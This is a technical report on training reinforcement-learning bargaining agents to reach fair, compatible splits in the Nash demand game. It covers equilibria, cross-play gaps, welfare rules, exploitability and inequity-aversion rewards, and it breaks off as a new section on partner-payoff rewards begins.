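# Training AI Bargainers to Reach Fair and Compatible Splits

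## The demand game and how a learned bargainer is scored

Bargaining is the problem of dividing a gain that two parties can have only if they agree on the division. A buyer and a seller bargain over a price, and two states bargain over a border. John Nash gave the problem its standard mathematical form in 1950, and economists have since proposed several rules for dividing the gain fairly. The problem now matters in AI because developers train software agents to negotiate for people and companies. Much of the research on such agents uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and comes to favor the actions that brought higher rewards.

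*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) considers two companies that each train a negotiating system offline and then deploy it without consulting the other. Suppose the systems must split 10 units of savings from a joint project. Company A's agent trained with partners that took 5, and it demands 5. Company B's agent trained with a partner that settled for 3, and it demands 7. In training, both agents closed every deal and left nothing unclaimed. When they meet, their demands add up to 12, so there is no deal and both companies get nothing. Each demand was the best one available against the agent's training partner, so neither agent has a bug.

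### A game with too many equilibria

The standard model of this situation is the Nash demand game. Two players each demand a share of a pie at the same time. If the demands add up to no more than the pie, each player gets what it demanded. If they exceed it, the players are in deadlock and both get the disagreement payoff, which is zero unless stated otherwise. Guy, Homolová and Gaj (2022), in *Indirect Dynamic Negotiation in the Nash Demand Game*, study a repeated version in which demands are whole units of money, from 1 up to one unit less than the whole pie.

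A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing its own strategy alone. Every exact division of the pie is a Nash equilibrium. If a pie of 10 is split 6–4, the first player gets nothing by raising its demand to 7, because the total is then 11, and gets 5 instead of 6 by lowering its demand to 5. The same reasoning applies to the second player and to every other exact split, including 9–1 and 5–5. With whole-unit demands from 1 to 9, there are nine such equilibria.

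All nine are also Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other outcome gives one player more without giving the other less, so efficiency doesn't narrow the list either. (Demands of 3 and 5 aren't Pareto-optimal, because 2 units go to nobody.) The players rank the nine splits in opposite orders. An instruction to maximize payoff doesn't determine a demand until the partner's demand is fixed, because the best reply to 1 is 9 and the best reply to 9 is 1.

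People often get around this by picking an equilibrium that stands out, which Thomas Schelling called a focal point. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) gives each equilibrium a salience score and defines the focal point as the one that scores highest. A unique focal point then requires strong assumptions, including that both players use the same salience function and break ties in the same way, which separate training doesn't guarantee.

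### How a learner settles on a demand

Suppose the pie is 10 and the possible demands are 3, 5 and 7. This version of the game has three equilibria without randomization: 7–3, 5–5 and 3–7. It also has equilibria in which both players randomize, but these waste part of the pie on average. A demand of 3 is compatible with every possible demand, so it always earns exactly 3. A player who mixes 3 with other demands must therefore average 3 from each of those too. At least one player does this in every randomized equilibrium. If both do, their payoffs total 6 on average. If only one does, the other averages 5 and the total is 8.

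One of the simplest reinforcement learners, the Q-learner, keeps a table with an estimated value for each action. In *Decoding fairness* (2024), for example, two such learners split a pie in the ultimatum game, where one player makes an offer and the other accepts or refuses it, and each learner has one table for proposing and one for responding. After each round the learner moves the entry for the action it took some fraction of the way toward the reward it received. That fraction is the learning rate. (Full Q-learning also adds an estimate of future rewards, which drops out in a one-shot game.)

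Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, every entry starts at zero, and the partner always demands 7. When the learner tries 5 or 7, it gets nothing, so those entries stay at zero. Each time it tries 3, it gets 3, and that entry rises to 0.3, then 0.57, then 0.81, approaching 3. Since the learner mostly takes the action with the highest entry, it settles on 3. Against a partner that always demands 5, the same program with the same settings learns to demand 5, and against one that always demands 3, it learns to demand 7.

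In each case the learner has found a best response, the policy that earns a player the most against a given partner or mix of partners. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness. Guy and colleagues make this dependence on the partner explicit by writing the game as a single-player decision problem. The partner becomes part of the environment, so the player's model of how the environment reacts to its actions is a model of its partner. Such a learner gets no information about partners it never meets.

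When both players learn at once, the split they reach depends on where they started. Torsell, in *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, simulated this on a pie of 10 with demands of 2.5, 5 and 7.5. His learners used fictitious play rather than Q-learning. In fictitious play, a player tallies its partner's past demands, treats the tallies as probabilities, and makes the demand with the highest expected payoff. Each pair played 50 rounds from random starting beliefs. Two selfish learners reached the equal split in about 82 percent of runs and each of the two unequal splits in about 9 percent, taking about 6 rounds on average. Once a pair reaches one of these equilibria, it stays there, because every further round confirms what each player already expects.

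The unequal runs can occur even when the players differ only in their starting beliefs. *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* (2024) makes a similar point about a game in which players alternate offers for a limited number of rounds. It gives conditions under which a learning algorithm converges to an unequal equilibrium because of the repeated play, not because of inequality in the training data.

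### Self-play and cross-play

Self-play scores agents with the partners they trained with, and cross-play scores agents that trained separately. Torsell's figures show how far apart the two scores can be. Suppose someone froze all his selfish learners at their final demands and then paired learners from different runs. About 82 percent of them would demand 5, 9 percent would demand 7.5 and 9 percent would demand 2.5. Roughly 16 percent of these meetings would deadlock, and another 16 percent would leave part of the pie unclaimed. The average payoff would fall from 5.0 in self-play to about 4.0. (This is arithmetic on the published shares, not an experiment that Torsell ran, and learners that kept adapting would recover some of the loss.)

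Researchers have measured gaps of this kind in richer environments. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes an experiment that trained agents several times with the same code, rewards and amount of training, changing only the random seed, and then paired players from different runs. In one simple domain where the agents could see almost everything, players that had learned together earned an average return of 30.44, while players from different runs earned 20.03, a loss of 34.2 percent.

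This gap doesn't always appear. For the self-trained driving agents in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), cross-play results closely matched self-play results on every pair of cities tested. The comparison for agents moved from Boston to Singapore used five independently trained copies. One plausible reason for the close match is that two drivers mostly agree on which outcomes are good, since neither gains from a collision and there are few sensible ways to share a road, whereas players in the demand game agree only that deadlock is bad.

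Cross-play tests also vary in how different the paired agents are. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), a study of the cooperative card game Hanabi, distinguishes pairs of agents trained independently with the same algorithm from pairs trained with different algorithms. Stastny and colleagues similarly distinguish agents trained on the same notion of a good joint outcome from agents trained on different notions, and in their bargaining environments cross-play fails much more often when the notions differ. Two companies that don't consult each other should expect to differ in both algorithm and fairness rule, so cross-play between runs of one company's training code is an optimistic test.

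### Rules for scoring a split

Judging whether a split is fair requires a rule, such as a welfare function, which gives each pair of payoffs a single score. Stastny and colleagues list four common welfare functions. Below, V1 and V2 are the players' payoffs, d1 and d2 are their disagreement payoffs, and M1 and M2 are the highest payoffs each player could get in the game.

- Sum (utilitarian): V1 + V2, as large as possible.
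- Nash product: (V1 − d1) × (V2 − d2), as large as possible.
- Smaller gain (egalitarian): min(V1 − d1, V2 − d2), as large as possible among Pareto-optimal outcomes.
- Kalai-Smorodinsky: |(V1 − d1)/(V2 − d2) − (M1 − d1)/(M2 − d2)|, as small as possible among Pareto-optimal outcomes.

The last formula, Kalai-Smorodinsky, requires the players' gains to be in the same ratio as the largest gains each could have hoped for. On the 3/5/7 pie, maximizing the Nash product, maximizing the smaller gain and applying Kalai-Smorodinsky all give 5–5. The sum of the gains is 10 for every exact division, so maximizing it doesn't favor any of them.

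All four rules are impartial, meaning that the score stays the same if the players swap names. This alone rules out some equilibria. Stastny and colleagues describe a game with two Pareto-optimal equilibria, whose payoffs are (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second player prefers the latter, but it has a lower total, more inequality and a lower payoff for the worse-off player, and no impartial welfare function would select it.

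### Three separate scores

A learned bargainer can do well or badly on three things that are easy to confuse: the fairness of the split it reaches, its compatibility, and its exploitability. Compatibility is how often the agent closes a deal with partners it didn't train with, and how much of the pie the deal uses. An agent that always demands 3 is perfectly compatible but easy to exploit.

*Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) chose five bargaining agents to play against humans by simulating every pairing in a pool of agents, a 113 by 113 table. It scored the results in three ways, using the agent's own return to find the most competitive agents, the sum of payoffs to find the most collaborative, and the Nash product to find the fairest. These scores don't always conflict, and among the independently trained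 learners a single agent came top on all three.

Deployed language models also need more than one score. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, one of them a Nash demand game. Anthropic's models demanded between 32 and 41 percent of the pie. Two agents that both demand in that range will always reach a deal, but they leave 18 to 36 percent of the pie unclaimed. Across models, average demands in cross-play ranged from 32 to 51 percent and didn't track how often a model cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, so cooperation in one game is poor evidence about demands in another. These averages don't show how often individual demands were incompatible, and the cross-play data cover only 16 mostly low-cost models.

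Exploitability has no single definition outside zero-sum games. *Student of Games* (2021) explains why it is well defined in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Each such game has a unique value, the payoff that a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. Exploitability is how much a player loses on average against a best response, relative to playing an equilibrium. Equilibrium strategies are also interchangeable, so one player's strategy from one equilibrium and the other player's strategy from another still form an equilibrium.

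The demand game has neither property. A player gets 3, 5 or 7 depending on the equilibrium, so there is no single value against which to measure its losses. And if one player plays its part of the 7–3 equilibrium while the other plays its part of the 3–7 equilibrium, both demand 7 and deadlock.

NashConv, a related measure, doesn't help much because it can't distinguish a player who is taken advantage of from an equal partner. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which describes a software library for reinforcement learning in games, defines NashConv as the sum of what each player could gain by switching alone to a best response, and uses it to define exploitability only for constant-sum games. NashConv is zero at both 7–3 and 5–5, because neither player can gain by switching.

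DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021), in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, avoid this problem by measuring from a fair value instead. Roughly, they count an algorithm as exploitable if a partner can earn more than its fair share by using a policy against which the algorithm can't get close to its own fair value. Their example is the game of Chicken. If both players yield, each gets 0.5; if only one yields, it gets 0.25 and the other gets 1; if neither yields, both get 0. The fair outcome is to take turns yielding, which averages 0.625 each. Against a partner that never yields, the best response is to always yield, so a learner that simply best-responds lets that partner collect 1 per round.

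The rest of this report uses a simpler definition based on the same idea. An agent's exploitability is the most a partner can get by choosing its policy against that agent, minus the partner's share under the agent's own fairness rule. If the agent has no fairness rule, the equal split serves as the reference. The table applies this definition to three fixed agents on the 3/5/7 pie, with the equal split as the rule.

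| Agent | Payoff against its own copy | Payoff against a partner demanding 7 | Most a partner can get | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always demands 3 | 3 (4 units unclaimed) | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Always demands 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Always demands 7 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The agent that always demands half can't be exploited, because no partner can get more than 5 from it. It still earns nothing from a partner that demands 7. This loss comes from deadlock rather than exploitation, since the partner also gets nothing and would have done better by demanding 5. Exploitability concerns partners that choose their policy to profit from the agent, while deadlock losses can come from partners that aren't responding to the agent at all, such as those another company trained on different opponents and then froze.

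The bottom row shows that low exploitability on its own is not evidence that an agent is fair. A greedy agent has zero exploitability, and it would also have zero under a self-serving rule that assigned it 7.

### The 3/5/7 example

The running example adds a population of partners to this game. The pie is 10 and the possible demands are 3, 5 and 7. A share q of the partners demand 7, and the rest demand 5. The agent can't tell in advance which kind it is facing.

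A selfish agent, one that maximizes its own expected payoff and nothing else, compares three numbers:

- Demanding 7 earns 0, since no partner demands 3.
- Demanding 5 earns 5(1 − q), since it succeeds only with the partners that demand 5.
- Demanding 3 earns 3, since it fits with everyone.

The selfish agent stops demanding the equal split when 3 is more than 5(1 − q), which happens once q, the share of greedy partners, exceeds 0.4. If 30 percent of partners are greedy, demanding 5 earns 3.5 on average, which is more than conceding earns, even with the deadlocks. If 60 percent are greedy, demanding 5 earns only 2, so the agent concedes. With Torsell's demands of 2.5, 5 and 7.5, the threshold would be 50 percent, because conceding earns 2.5 instead of 3.

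The same training method produces an agent with exploitability 0 when q is 0.3 and 2 when q is 0.6, with only the partners changed. Below the 40 percent threshold, a partner that demands 7 gets nothing from the selfish agent, while one that demands 5 gets 5. Above it, the partner that demands 7 gets 7, and the one that demands 5 still gets 5. If the partners are learning too, or if their developers are watching the results, crossing the threshold gives them a reason to become even greedier.

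Each training method below faces this same mix of partners. If a method keeps the agent demanding 5 when q is above 0.4, deadlocks make the agent earn 5q − 2 less per game than it would by conceding. At q = 0.6, it loses 1 of the 3 units that a selfish agent would have earned by conceding.

### Symmetric and asymmetric games

The 3/5/7 example is easier than many real negotiations in that it is symmetric. A two-player game is symmetric if, whenever the players can reach payoffs (a, b), they can also reach (b, a). Every finite symmetric game has an equilibrium in which both players use the same strategy, which gives separately trained agents an obvious candidate to converge on, in this case the 5–5 split.

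Symmetry helps even when no equal split is available. In an example from Stastny and colleagues, two players must choose the same one of two activities, with payoffs of (3, 2) for one and (2, 3) for the other. If both players can see the same fair coin, they can flip it to choose the activity and expect 2.5 each. This arrangement is optimal under every impartial welfare function, though the alternatives are equally good under the sum of payoffs.

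The asymmetric version changes the payoffs to (4, 1) and (2, 2). The first activity has the larger sum, and the second gives the worse-off player more. A coin flip between them has the highest Nash product, with expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5 and a product of 4.5, against 4 for either activity alone. Swapping the players' roles now changes the game, so a training method that finds the fair split by treating the roles as interchangeable no longer works. Several of the methods below depend on this kind of symmetry, or on one unit of payoff meaning the same to both sides. Two companies with different costs, alternatives and stakes will usually be in the asymmetric case.

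## Rewards that penalize unequal splits

A selfish learner on the 3/5/7 pie concedes when more than 40 percent of its partners demand 7, because its reward counts only its own units. One remedy is to change the reward so that a lopsided deal is worth less to the learner than the units it brings. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for this in 1999 to explain why people in experiments turn down free money when the other side would get much more, a pattern called inequity aversion.

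### The utility, term by term

With V1 and V2 as the two players' payoffs, player 1's utility is:

U1 = V1 − α × max(V2 − V1, 0) − β × max(V1 − V2, 0)

V1 is the player's own money. The α term applies only when player 1 is behind, and it subtracts α for every unit of the gap. The β term does the same, with its own weight, when player 1 is ahead. If the payoffs are equal, both penalties vanish, and this includes the case where both players get nothing. A deadlock therefore has a utility of exactly zero. (For larger groups, the formula averages the gaps over all the other players.)

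De Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008), in *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, trained bargaining agents with this utility and set out the usual limits on the weights. People mind being behind more than being ahead, so α is normally larger than β. A negative β would mean a player likes inequality, and a β above 1 would make a player throw away its own money just to close the gap. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) gives typical estimates for people of 0.6 to 1.0 for α and 0.2 to 0.3 for β.

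In the training procedure of de Jong and colleagues, the learner picks a demand, the rules of the game turn the demands into payoffs, the formula turns the payoffs into utilities, and the learner updates on its utility instead of its payoff. The learner therefore needs its partner's payoff, which is easy to work out in the demand game as long as it observes the partner's demand.

When the Q-learner from the earlier example demands 3 against a partner that always demands 7, it ends up 4 units behind, so its reward is 3 − 4α. If α is 0.5, the reward is 1, and the Q-value for 3 rises from 0.1 to 0.19 and continues toward 1. The Q-values for 5 and 7 stay at zero, so the learner still settles on 3. If α is 1, the reward is −1, the Q-value for 3 falls below zero, and the learner goes back to demanding 5 or 7. It has no reason to prefer one over the other, since both lead to deadlock and earn nothing.

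### The lowest share worth accepting

Suppose the pie has size 1 and a deal would give the agent a share s of less than half. The partner gets 1 − s, the agent is behind by 1 − 2s, and the deal's utility is s − α(1 − 2s). Deadlock is worth zero, so the agent accepts only if

s − α(1 − 2s) ≥ 0, which rearranges to s ≥ α/(1 + 2α).

The smallest share the agent accepts is 1/6 of the pie at α = 0.25, 1/4 at 0.5 and 1/3 at 1, and it approaches but never reaches one half as α grows. An agent refuses a share s only if α exceeds s/(1 − 2s), which is 0.75 for a share of 30 percent, 2 for 40 percent and 4.5 for 45 percent. To refuse mildly unfair deals, an agent needs a much larger α than people seem to have.

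The floor removes some of the nine equilibria of the whole-unit game on a pie of 10. If both players have α = 0.25, seven exact splits remain, from 2–8 to 8–2. At 0.5 there are five, and at 1 there are three: 4–6, 5–5 and 6–4. The 5–5 split is the only one left when α is above 2, and if players can demand any amount, no value of α leaves just one. Two developers who both train at α = 1 can still produce agents that each demand 6.

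The penalty also creates an equilibrium in which both players demand 7 and get nothing. Two selfish players would not stay there, because either one can gain by dropping to 3. When both players have α = 1, dropping to 3 is worth −1 and staying at 7 is worth 0, so neither player changes demand. The payoff tables in Torsell have the same deadlock equilibrium from α = 0.5 upward, because the low demand in his game is exactly a quarter of the pie.

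### The penalty for being ahead

The β term removes no equilibrium as long as β is below 1. Suppose the partner demands 3 units of a 10-unit pie. Demanding 7 is worth 7 − 4β to the agent, demanding 5 is worth 5 − 2β, and demanding 3 is worth 3. Demanding 7 is worth the most for every β below 1, and at β = 1 all three are worth 3. Taking the rest of the pie stays the best reply because the partner gets 3 units either way, so demanding less narrows the gap only by leaving money unclaimed.

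In the ultimatum game β matters at lower values, because every unit the proposer gives up goes to the responder. Giving up one unit closes the gap by two, so a proposer prefers the equal split once β exceeds 0.5. Consistent with this, De Jong and colleagues found that when the responder couldn't refuse, a proposer with β = 0.7 learned to give away half of a pie of 100, while one with β = 0.3, near the human estimates, kept all 100. So guilt at human levels doesn't restrain a player whose offer can't be refused, and in the demand game even guilt well above human levels leaves the lopsided equilibria in place.

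### The 3/5/7 example with a penalty

In the running example, no partner demands 3, so the agent is never ahead and only α matters. Demanding 7 still earns 0 and demanding 5 still earns 5(1 − q), since equal deals and deadlocks carry no penalty. Demanding 3 now earns 3 − 2α with a partner that demands 5, and 3 − 4α with one that demands 7, for an average of 3 − 2α − 2αq.

The agent concedes once q, the share of greedy partners, exceeds (2 + 2α)/(5 − 2α). This threshold is 40 percent at α = 0, 56 percent at 0.25 and 75 percent at 0.5. At α = 0.75 it reaches 100 percent, so the agent never gains by conceding. Part of the increase occurs because an agent that demands 3 also ends up 2 units behind fair partners, while another 2 units go unclaimed.

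| α | Floor on a pie of 10 | Greedy partners needed before it concedes (3/5/7) | Exploitability when any demand is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40% | 5 |
| 0.25 | 1.67 | 56% | 3.33 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 75% | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 3 | never | 2 |
| 1 | 3.33 | never | 1.67 |
| 5 | 4.55 | never | 0.45 |

The last column is for an agent that adjusts its demand to the partner in front of it, with the equal split as its fairness rule. A partner who knows α demands everything above the floor, and the agent's best response is to take the floor. On the 3/5/7 pie the same agent looks much safer, since above α = 0.75 the greedy partner has no demand between 5 and 7 to try. That safety is a feature of the coarse grid. If the partner could demand 6, an agent with α = 1 would settle for 4. (An agent frozen after training no longer has a floor, only the demand it learned. If that demand is 5, its exploitability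 is zero whatever α produced it.)

### Finding the floor

A proposer can learn the smallest share a responder will accept by trial and error, without being told α or anything else about the responder's utility. De Jong and colleagues trained a proposer against a responder with α = 0.6 that refused any deal with negative utility, so it needed at least about 27.3 percent. The proposer was a simple learner that kept a bell curve over possible demands and shifted it toward samples that earned more. On average, it ended up keeping 72.3 units out of 100 and leaving 27.7.

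A partner could measure a deployed language model's floor directly. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* describes a way to do this with ultimatum games on pies of 2 to 10 units, repeating each configuration 100 times. The lowest offer that a model accepts more than half the time is its switching point, and α follows from the floor formula. The gap between possible offers limits the precision of the estimate. A model that accepts 3 out of 10 and refuses 2 could have any α between about 0.33 and 0.75. On a pie of 2, the only offer between nothing and everything is the equal split, so the switching point gives almost no information about α. Still, the measurement takes little effort, and a company preparing to negotiate against a known model would have good reason to make it.

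An agent with a floor can also deadlock with partners that don't know the floor or can't act on it. At α = 0.5 and q just below 0.75, the agent holds out and earns 1.25 units per game, when conceding would have earned 3. An agent with α = 1 that meets only greedy, frozen partners earns nothing in every game, because the penalty makes taking 3 worth less to it than no deal. Deadlock also occurs if a partner wrongly assumes α is 0.25 and demands 8, since an agent with α = 0.5 refuses the remaining 2. The agent refuses every offer below its floor, whereas the policies in a later section refuse greedy demands at random and only as often as they need to.

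### Averse learners against selfish ones

Whether the penalty raises an agent's monetary payoff depends on how its partners react. Torsell gives the most direct evidence from a demand game. He ran learners with an inequity penalty through the same 50 rounds as the selfish learners described earlier, with the same demands of 2.5, 5 and 7.5. He used one weight for both directions of inequity, so α = β. He ran 100,000 simulations for each setting and measured payoffs in money, not utility. An agent that got 5 in every round would earn 250.

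Selfish pairs ended at the equal split about 82 percent of the time and earned 228 each. The table gives the results when one or both learners were averse to unequal splits.

| α | Mixed pairs ending at 5–5 | Selfish partner's payoff | Averse agent's payoff | Averse pairs ending at 5–5 | Payoff in averse pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 90% | 223 | 236 | 95% | 234 |
| 0.5 | 94% | 226 | 239 | 98% | 241 |
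| 0.75 | 97% | 230 | 240 | over 99% | 247 |
| 1 | 100% | 235 | 240 | 100% | 250 |

The inequality-averse agent earns more than its selfish partner because, when unsure what the other will demand, it is far less willing to yield and only slightly less willing to press for more. Suppose an agent thinks its partner will demand either 5 or 7.5. A selfish agent drops its demand to 2.5 once it puts the chance of 7.5 above 50 percent, but an agent with α = 0.25 waits until that chance passes about 71 percent. If the partner might instead demand 2.5 or 5, the selfish agent demands 7.5 once the chance of 2.5 passes 67 percent, and the averse agent does so once it passes 73 percent. These thresholds are calculated from Torsell's payoffs.

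When a mixed pair ended at an unequal split, the averse agent usually got the larger share. At α = 0.25, the averse agent finished ahead in 7.2 percent of runs and the selfish partner in 2.1 percent. Each unequal run leaves the two players about 250 units apart after 50 rounds, which accounts for nearly all of the 13-unit difference in their average payoffs. At α = 0.5 and above, the selfish player never finished ahead.

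Averse pairs gain instead by reaching an equilibrium sooner. At α = 0.25 they took 2.8 rounds on average, compared with about 6 for selfish pairs. Every round before equilibrium wastes some of the pie. At α = 1 both players demand 5 from the first round.

The averse agents' advantage depends on how unequal the demands are. With demands of 3, 5 and 7 and α = 0.25, selfish pairs earned 234 and averse pairs 240, while in mixed pairs the selfish agent earned 230 and the averse one 243. With demands of 4, 5 and 6, the advantage disappeared, and both members of a mixed pair earned 222, the same as selfish pairs. This fits the floor formula, since a 40 percent share is far above what an agent with α = 0.25 would refuse.

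Torsell used these payoffs to study evolution, with each type multiplying in proportion to its earnings. The averse type earned more against both types, so it took over in 990 of 1,000 simulated populations of 200 agents. The 10 exceptions all started with very few averse agents. Developers who copied whichever agents earned most would face a similar pressure. But Torsell notes that his populations contain only two types and play only one game, and that other preferences or games could change the result. He also contrasts his work with a 2023 study by Kim and Lee, in which inequity aversion evolved when players knew each other's type, but not reliably when they were unsure of it.

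### Partners that don't adapt

All of Torsell's partners were learning too. An inequality-averse agent that refuses to yield does well because its selfish partner learns to demand only 5. He didn't test a partner that never adapts, such as the frozen agent from another company that always demands 7.

Under his learning rule, each player starts with a random weight between 0 and 1 on each of the partner's three demands, and each round it adds 0.02 to the weight on the demand it saw. Suppose a player starts with 0.5 on each demand and its partner always demands 7.5. A selfish player starts to concede after about 25 rounds and collects 2.5 a round for the rest of the game, or roughly 60 units. An averse player with α = 0.25 would need more than 75 rounds to concede, so it earns nothing in the 50-round game. At α = 1 it would never concede. The aversion that earned the agent 236 against a learner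 therefore earns it nothing here, and the selfish agent does better. How much this matters in practice depends on how many partners are frozen, and the same issue arises with q in the 3/5/7 example.

De Jong and colleagues also trained a pair of learners on the demand game, both with α = 0.6 and β = 0.3. Either could cancel a deal that gave it negative utility, but neither ever did. They ended with 48.2 units each out of 100 in all 1,000 runs. They started from the equal split, though the study reports that other workable starting splits made no significant difference. With the standard update rule, no run kept a working agreement, because a learner whose two trial demands both deadlocked got no information. The study therefore treated the lower of two failed demands as the better one, which pushes learners to concede after a deadlock. This push made the demands compatible. The penalty may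 still have helped to keep the pair near the middle, since a player who is behind gains 1.6 in utility from each extra unit and one who is ahead gains only 0.7.

A penalty can also help a pair take turns when no equal split exists. *Loss Aversion Fosters Coordination Among Independent Reinforcement Learners* (Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla, 2020) uses a game in which two players each head for a large or a small reward, and both get nothing if they choose the same one. One player can always take the large reward, or the two can alternate. In the simple version of the game, plain Q-learners could reliably learn to alternate only with very patient settings and more than 100,000 episodes, whereas people took around 25. A penalty for being behind (α = 0.5, β = 0) produced alternation within 10,000 episodes. The penalty compared the players' total rewards over the last two episodes, which the study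 describes as important for its results. Some pairs still deadlocked, choosing the same reward every time.

### A bonus for equal payoffs

Developers can also reward equality instead of penalizing the gap between payoffs. Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of fairness in multi-objective reinforcement learning framework*, did this for Q-learners in the ultimatum game. The proposer could offer 0.3, 0.5 or 0.8 of the pie, and the responder chose one of the same three numbers as the least it would accept. Each player kept two tables, one for money and one for fairness. The fairness table received a fixed reward r whenever the two payoffs were equal and nothing otherwise. The player acted on a weighted average of the two tables, with weight ω on fairness.

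Even without the bonus (ω = 0), about 85 percent of offers were equal splits. This baseline comes from the same group's earlier work in *Decoding fairness*, where the result depended on the size of the low offer. When the low offer was 0.1, nearly all play was fair, and when it was 0.45, fair and low offers were about equally common. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) explains that a patient responder refuses low offers now so that the proposer raises them later. This works only if the same two players meet again, so patience doesn't help two companies' agents that meet once.

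Adding the bonus raised equal offers from 85 percent to nearly 100. With r = 0.2 and a weight of 0.2, responders mostly insisted on 0.5. With a weight of 0.5 they mostly accepted 0.3, and with 0.8 they again mostly insisted on 0.5. Zhang and colleagues call the responders that accepted 0.3 forgiving. The proposers these responders faced offered half because of their own fairness reward, so the responders no longer needed a high threshold to keep offers up. Accepting 0.3 let them collect something when a proposer made a low offer by accident.

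This is a problem for cross-play. In self-play, the forgiving pair splits the pie equally every time, but its responder would accept 0.3 from a selfish proposer trained elsewhere, which gives it an exploitability of 0.2 of the pie. (The study didn't pair agents from different runs, so this is an inference from the thresholds.) Agents that have only met fair partners can stop rejecting unequal offers, and their training scores won't show it.

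In a second experiment, only the responder had the fairness reward, and the proposer was rewarded only for money. Offers fell to 0.3 when the fairness weight was low but moved to 0.5 as it rose, so a fairness reward on one side was enough to make a selfish partner learn to offer equal splits. The study also changed what the proposer could observe, and that change alone eliminated the baseline's fair play, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

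A deadlock is worth zero under the Fehr-Schmidt penalty, but a bonus for equality rewards it, because two payoffs of zero are equal. When the weight on fairness was close to 1, responders demanded 0.8 about as often as any other amount, even though the proposer only ever offered half, because a deadlock counted as fair. Suppose the bonus is worth b units on the 3/5/7 pie. An agent that demands 5 gets the bonus with or without a deal, so it concedes only if q exceeds (2 + b)/5, and it never concedes once b reaches 3. A developer who uses such a bonus should give it only for closed deals.

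### Deep learning and language models

Most deep-learning work with the Fehr-Schmidt utility goes back to Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. Players in a video-game world collect rewards at different moments, so a momentary gap means little. Their agents therefore compared running totals that fade over time, and each agent could see everyone's total.

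"Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas" tested groups of five agents in two games where each agent gains in the short run from actions that hurt the group. In Cleanup, agents collect apples that grow only if someone leaves to clear waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples stop growing back if agents pick an area bare. Aversion to being ahead helped most in Cleanup, where two of the five agents did most of the cleaning, but it worked only when enough of the group had it. Aversion to being behind helped most in Harvest, where a single averse agent could deter the others from overharvesting by fining them. The fines wasted a lot of reward, because each took 1 from its sender and 50 from its target. The strongest results came with a weight of α = 5 on being behind and β = 0.05 on being ahead.

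In these games, unlike in a demand game, no agent names a share and no deal can fail, so the cooperation that Hughes and colleagues measured doesn't show that averse agents would make compatible demands. One of their side experiments comes closer to bargaining. The player with fewer apples could press a button that destroyed the other player's remaining apples, with no benefit to itself, and agents averse to being behind pressed it. An agent below its floor in the demand game also denies its partner a larger share, but it gives up its own share to do so. Hughes and colleagues also call their guilty agents "quite exploitable," because a free-rider can benefit from their cleaning. In the demand game, a β below 1 doesn't make an agent exploitable in this way against a known demand, since its best reply is still to take the rest.

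Several 2026 studies use inequity aversion as a baseline for newer methods, again in social dilemmas. The baseline in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) compares players' rewards at the previous time step. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) studies dilemmas where the players' positions are unequal, and its baseline compares running totals in which older rewards count less, as Hughes and colleagues did.

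Developers could fine-tune a language model so that its choices follow a given utility. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) does this with supervised fine-tuning. It also reports how untuned GPT-4o responds to larger payoffs, which bears on whether a fixed α could describe such a model. The Fehr-Schmidt utility scales with the payoffs, so multiplying every payoff by 100 should not change the model's choices. In six sequential prisoner's dilemmas, where one player moves after seeing the other's choice, GPT-4o's average choices moved by at most 4 percentage points when the value of a point rose from 50 to 5,000 dollars. This result is consistent with the Fehr-Schmidt formula, but equally so with a purely selfish model or any other utility that scales in the same way.

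### Whose units?

The penalty subtracts one player's payoff from the other's, so both payoffs must be in the same unit. This is harmless on the 3/5/7 pie, but when companies with different costs and stakes bargain, the choice of unit can decide the outcome.

If each unit of the pie is worth 1 to the agent and 2 to its partner, a share s leaves the agent behind by 2(1 − s) − s, and its floor rises to 2α/(1 + 3α). At α = 0.5, the floor is 40 percent of the pie instead of 25, only because the partner gains more from each unit. A partner who expects this has a reason to understate what a unit is worth to it, and an agent trained by another company usually can't check the claim.

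An agent could instead ignore the partner's private values and compare how many units each side gets, or judge the partner's share by its own values. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) tried something like this in a five-player Cleanup game where two agents valued an apple at 2. The poorest agent's return was 224 with inequity-averse learners that judged others by their own values, compared with 117 with learners that used everyone's true rewards. In one variant, the agents ate almost the same number of apples, so the two that valued apples more got about twice the return of the others. According to the study, this wasn't a real test of whether such judgments mislead an agent, because that would need a strong penalty for being ahead, applied to true rewards, and the tuning procedure hadn't chosen one.

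In the demand game, two fair-minded agents can deadlock because they measure equality differently. Suppose they divide 10 units, each worth 1 to the first agent and 2 to the second. If the first agent wants both to get equal value, it demands 6.67 units and leaves 3.33 for the other. If the second agent wants both to get the same number of units, it demands 5. Their demands total 11.67 units, so both get nothing.

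## Rewards that count the partner's payoff

An inequality-averse agent that is behind treats its partner's gains as a cost. Developers can also do the opposite and add the partner's payoff to the agent's reward:

R1 = V1 + w × V2

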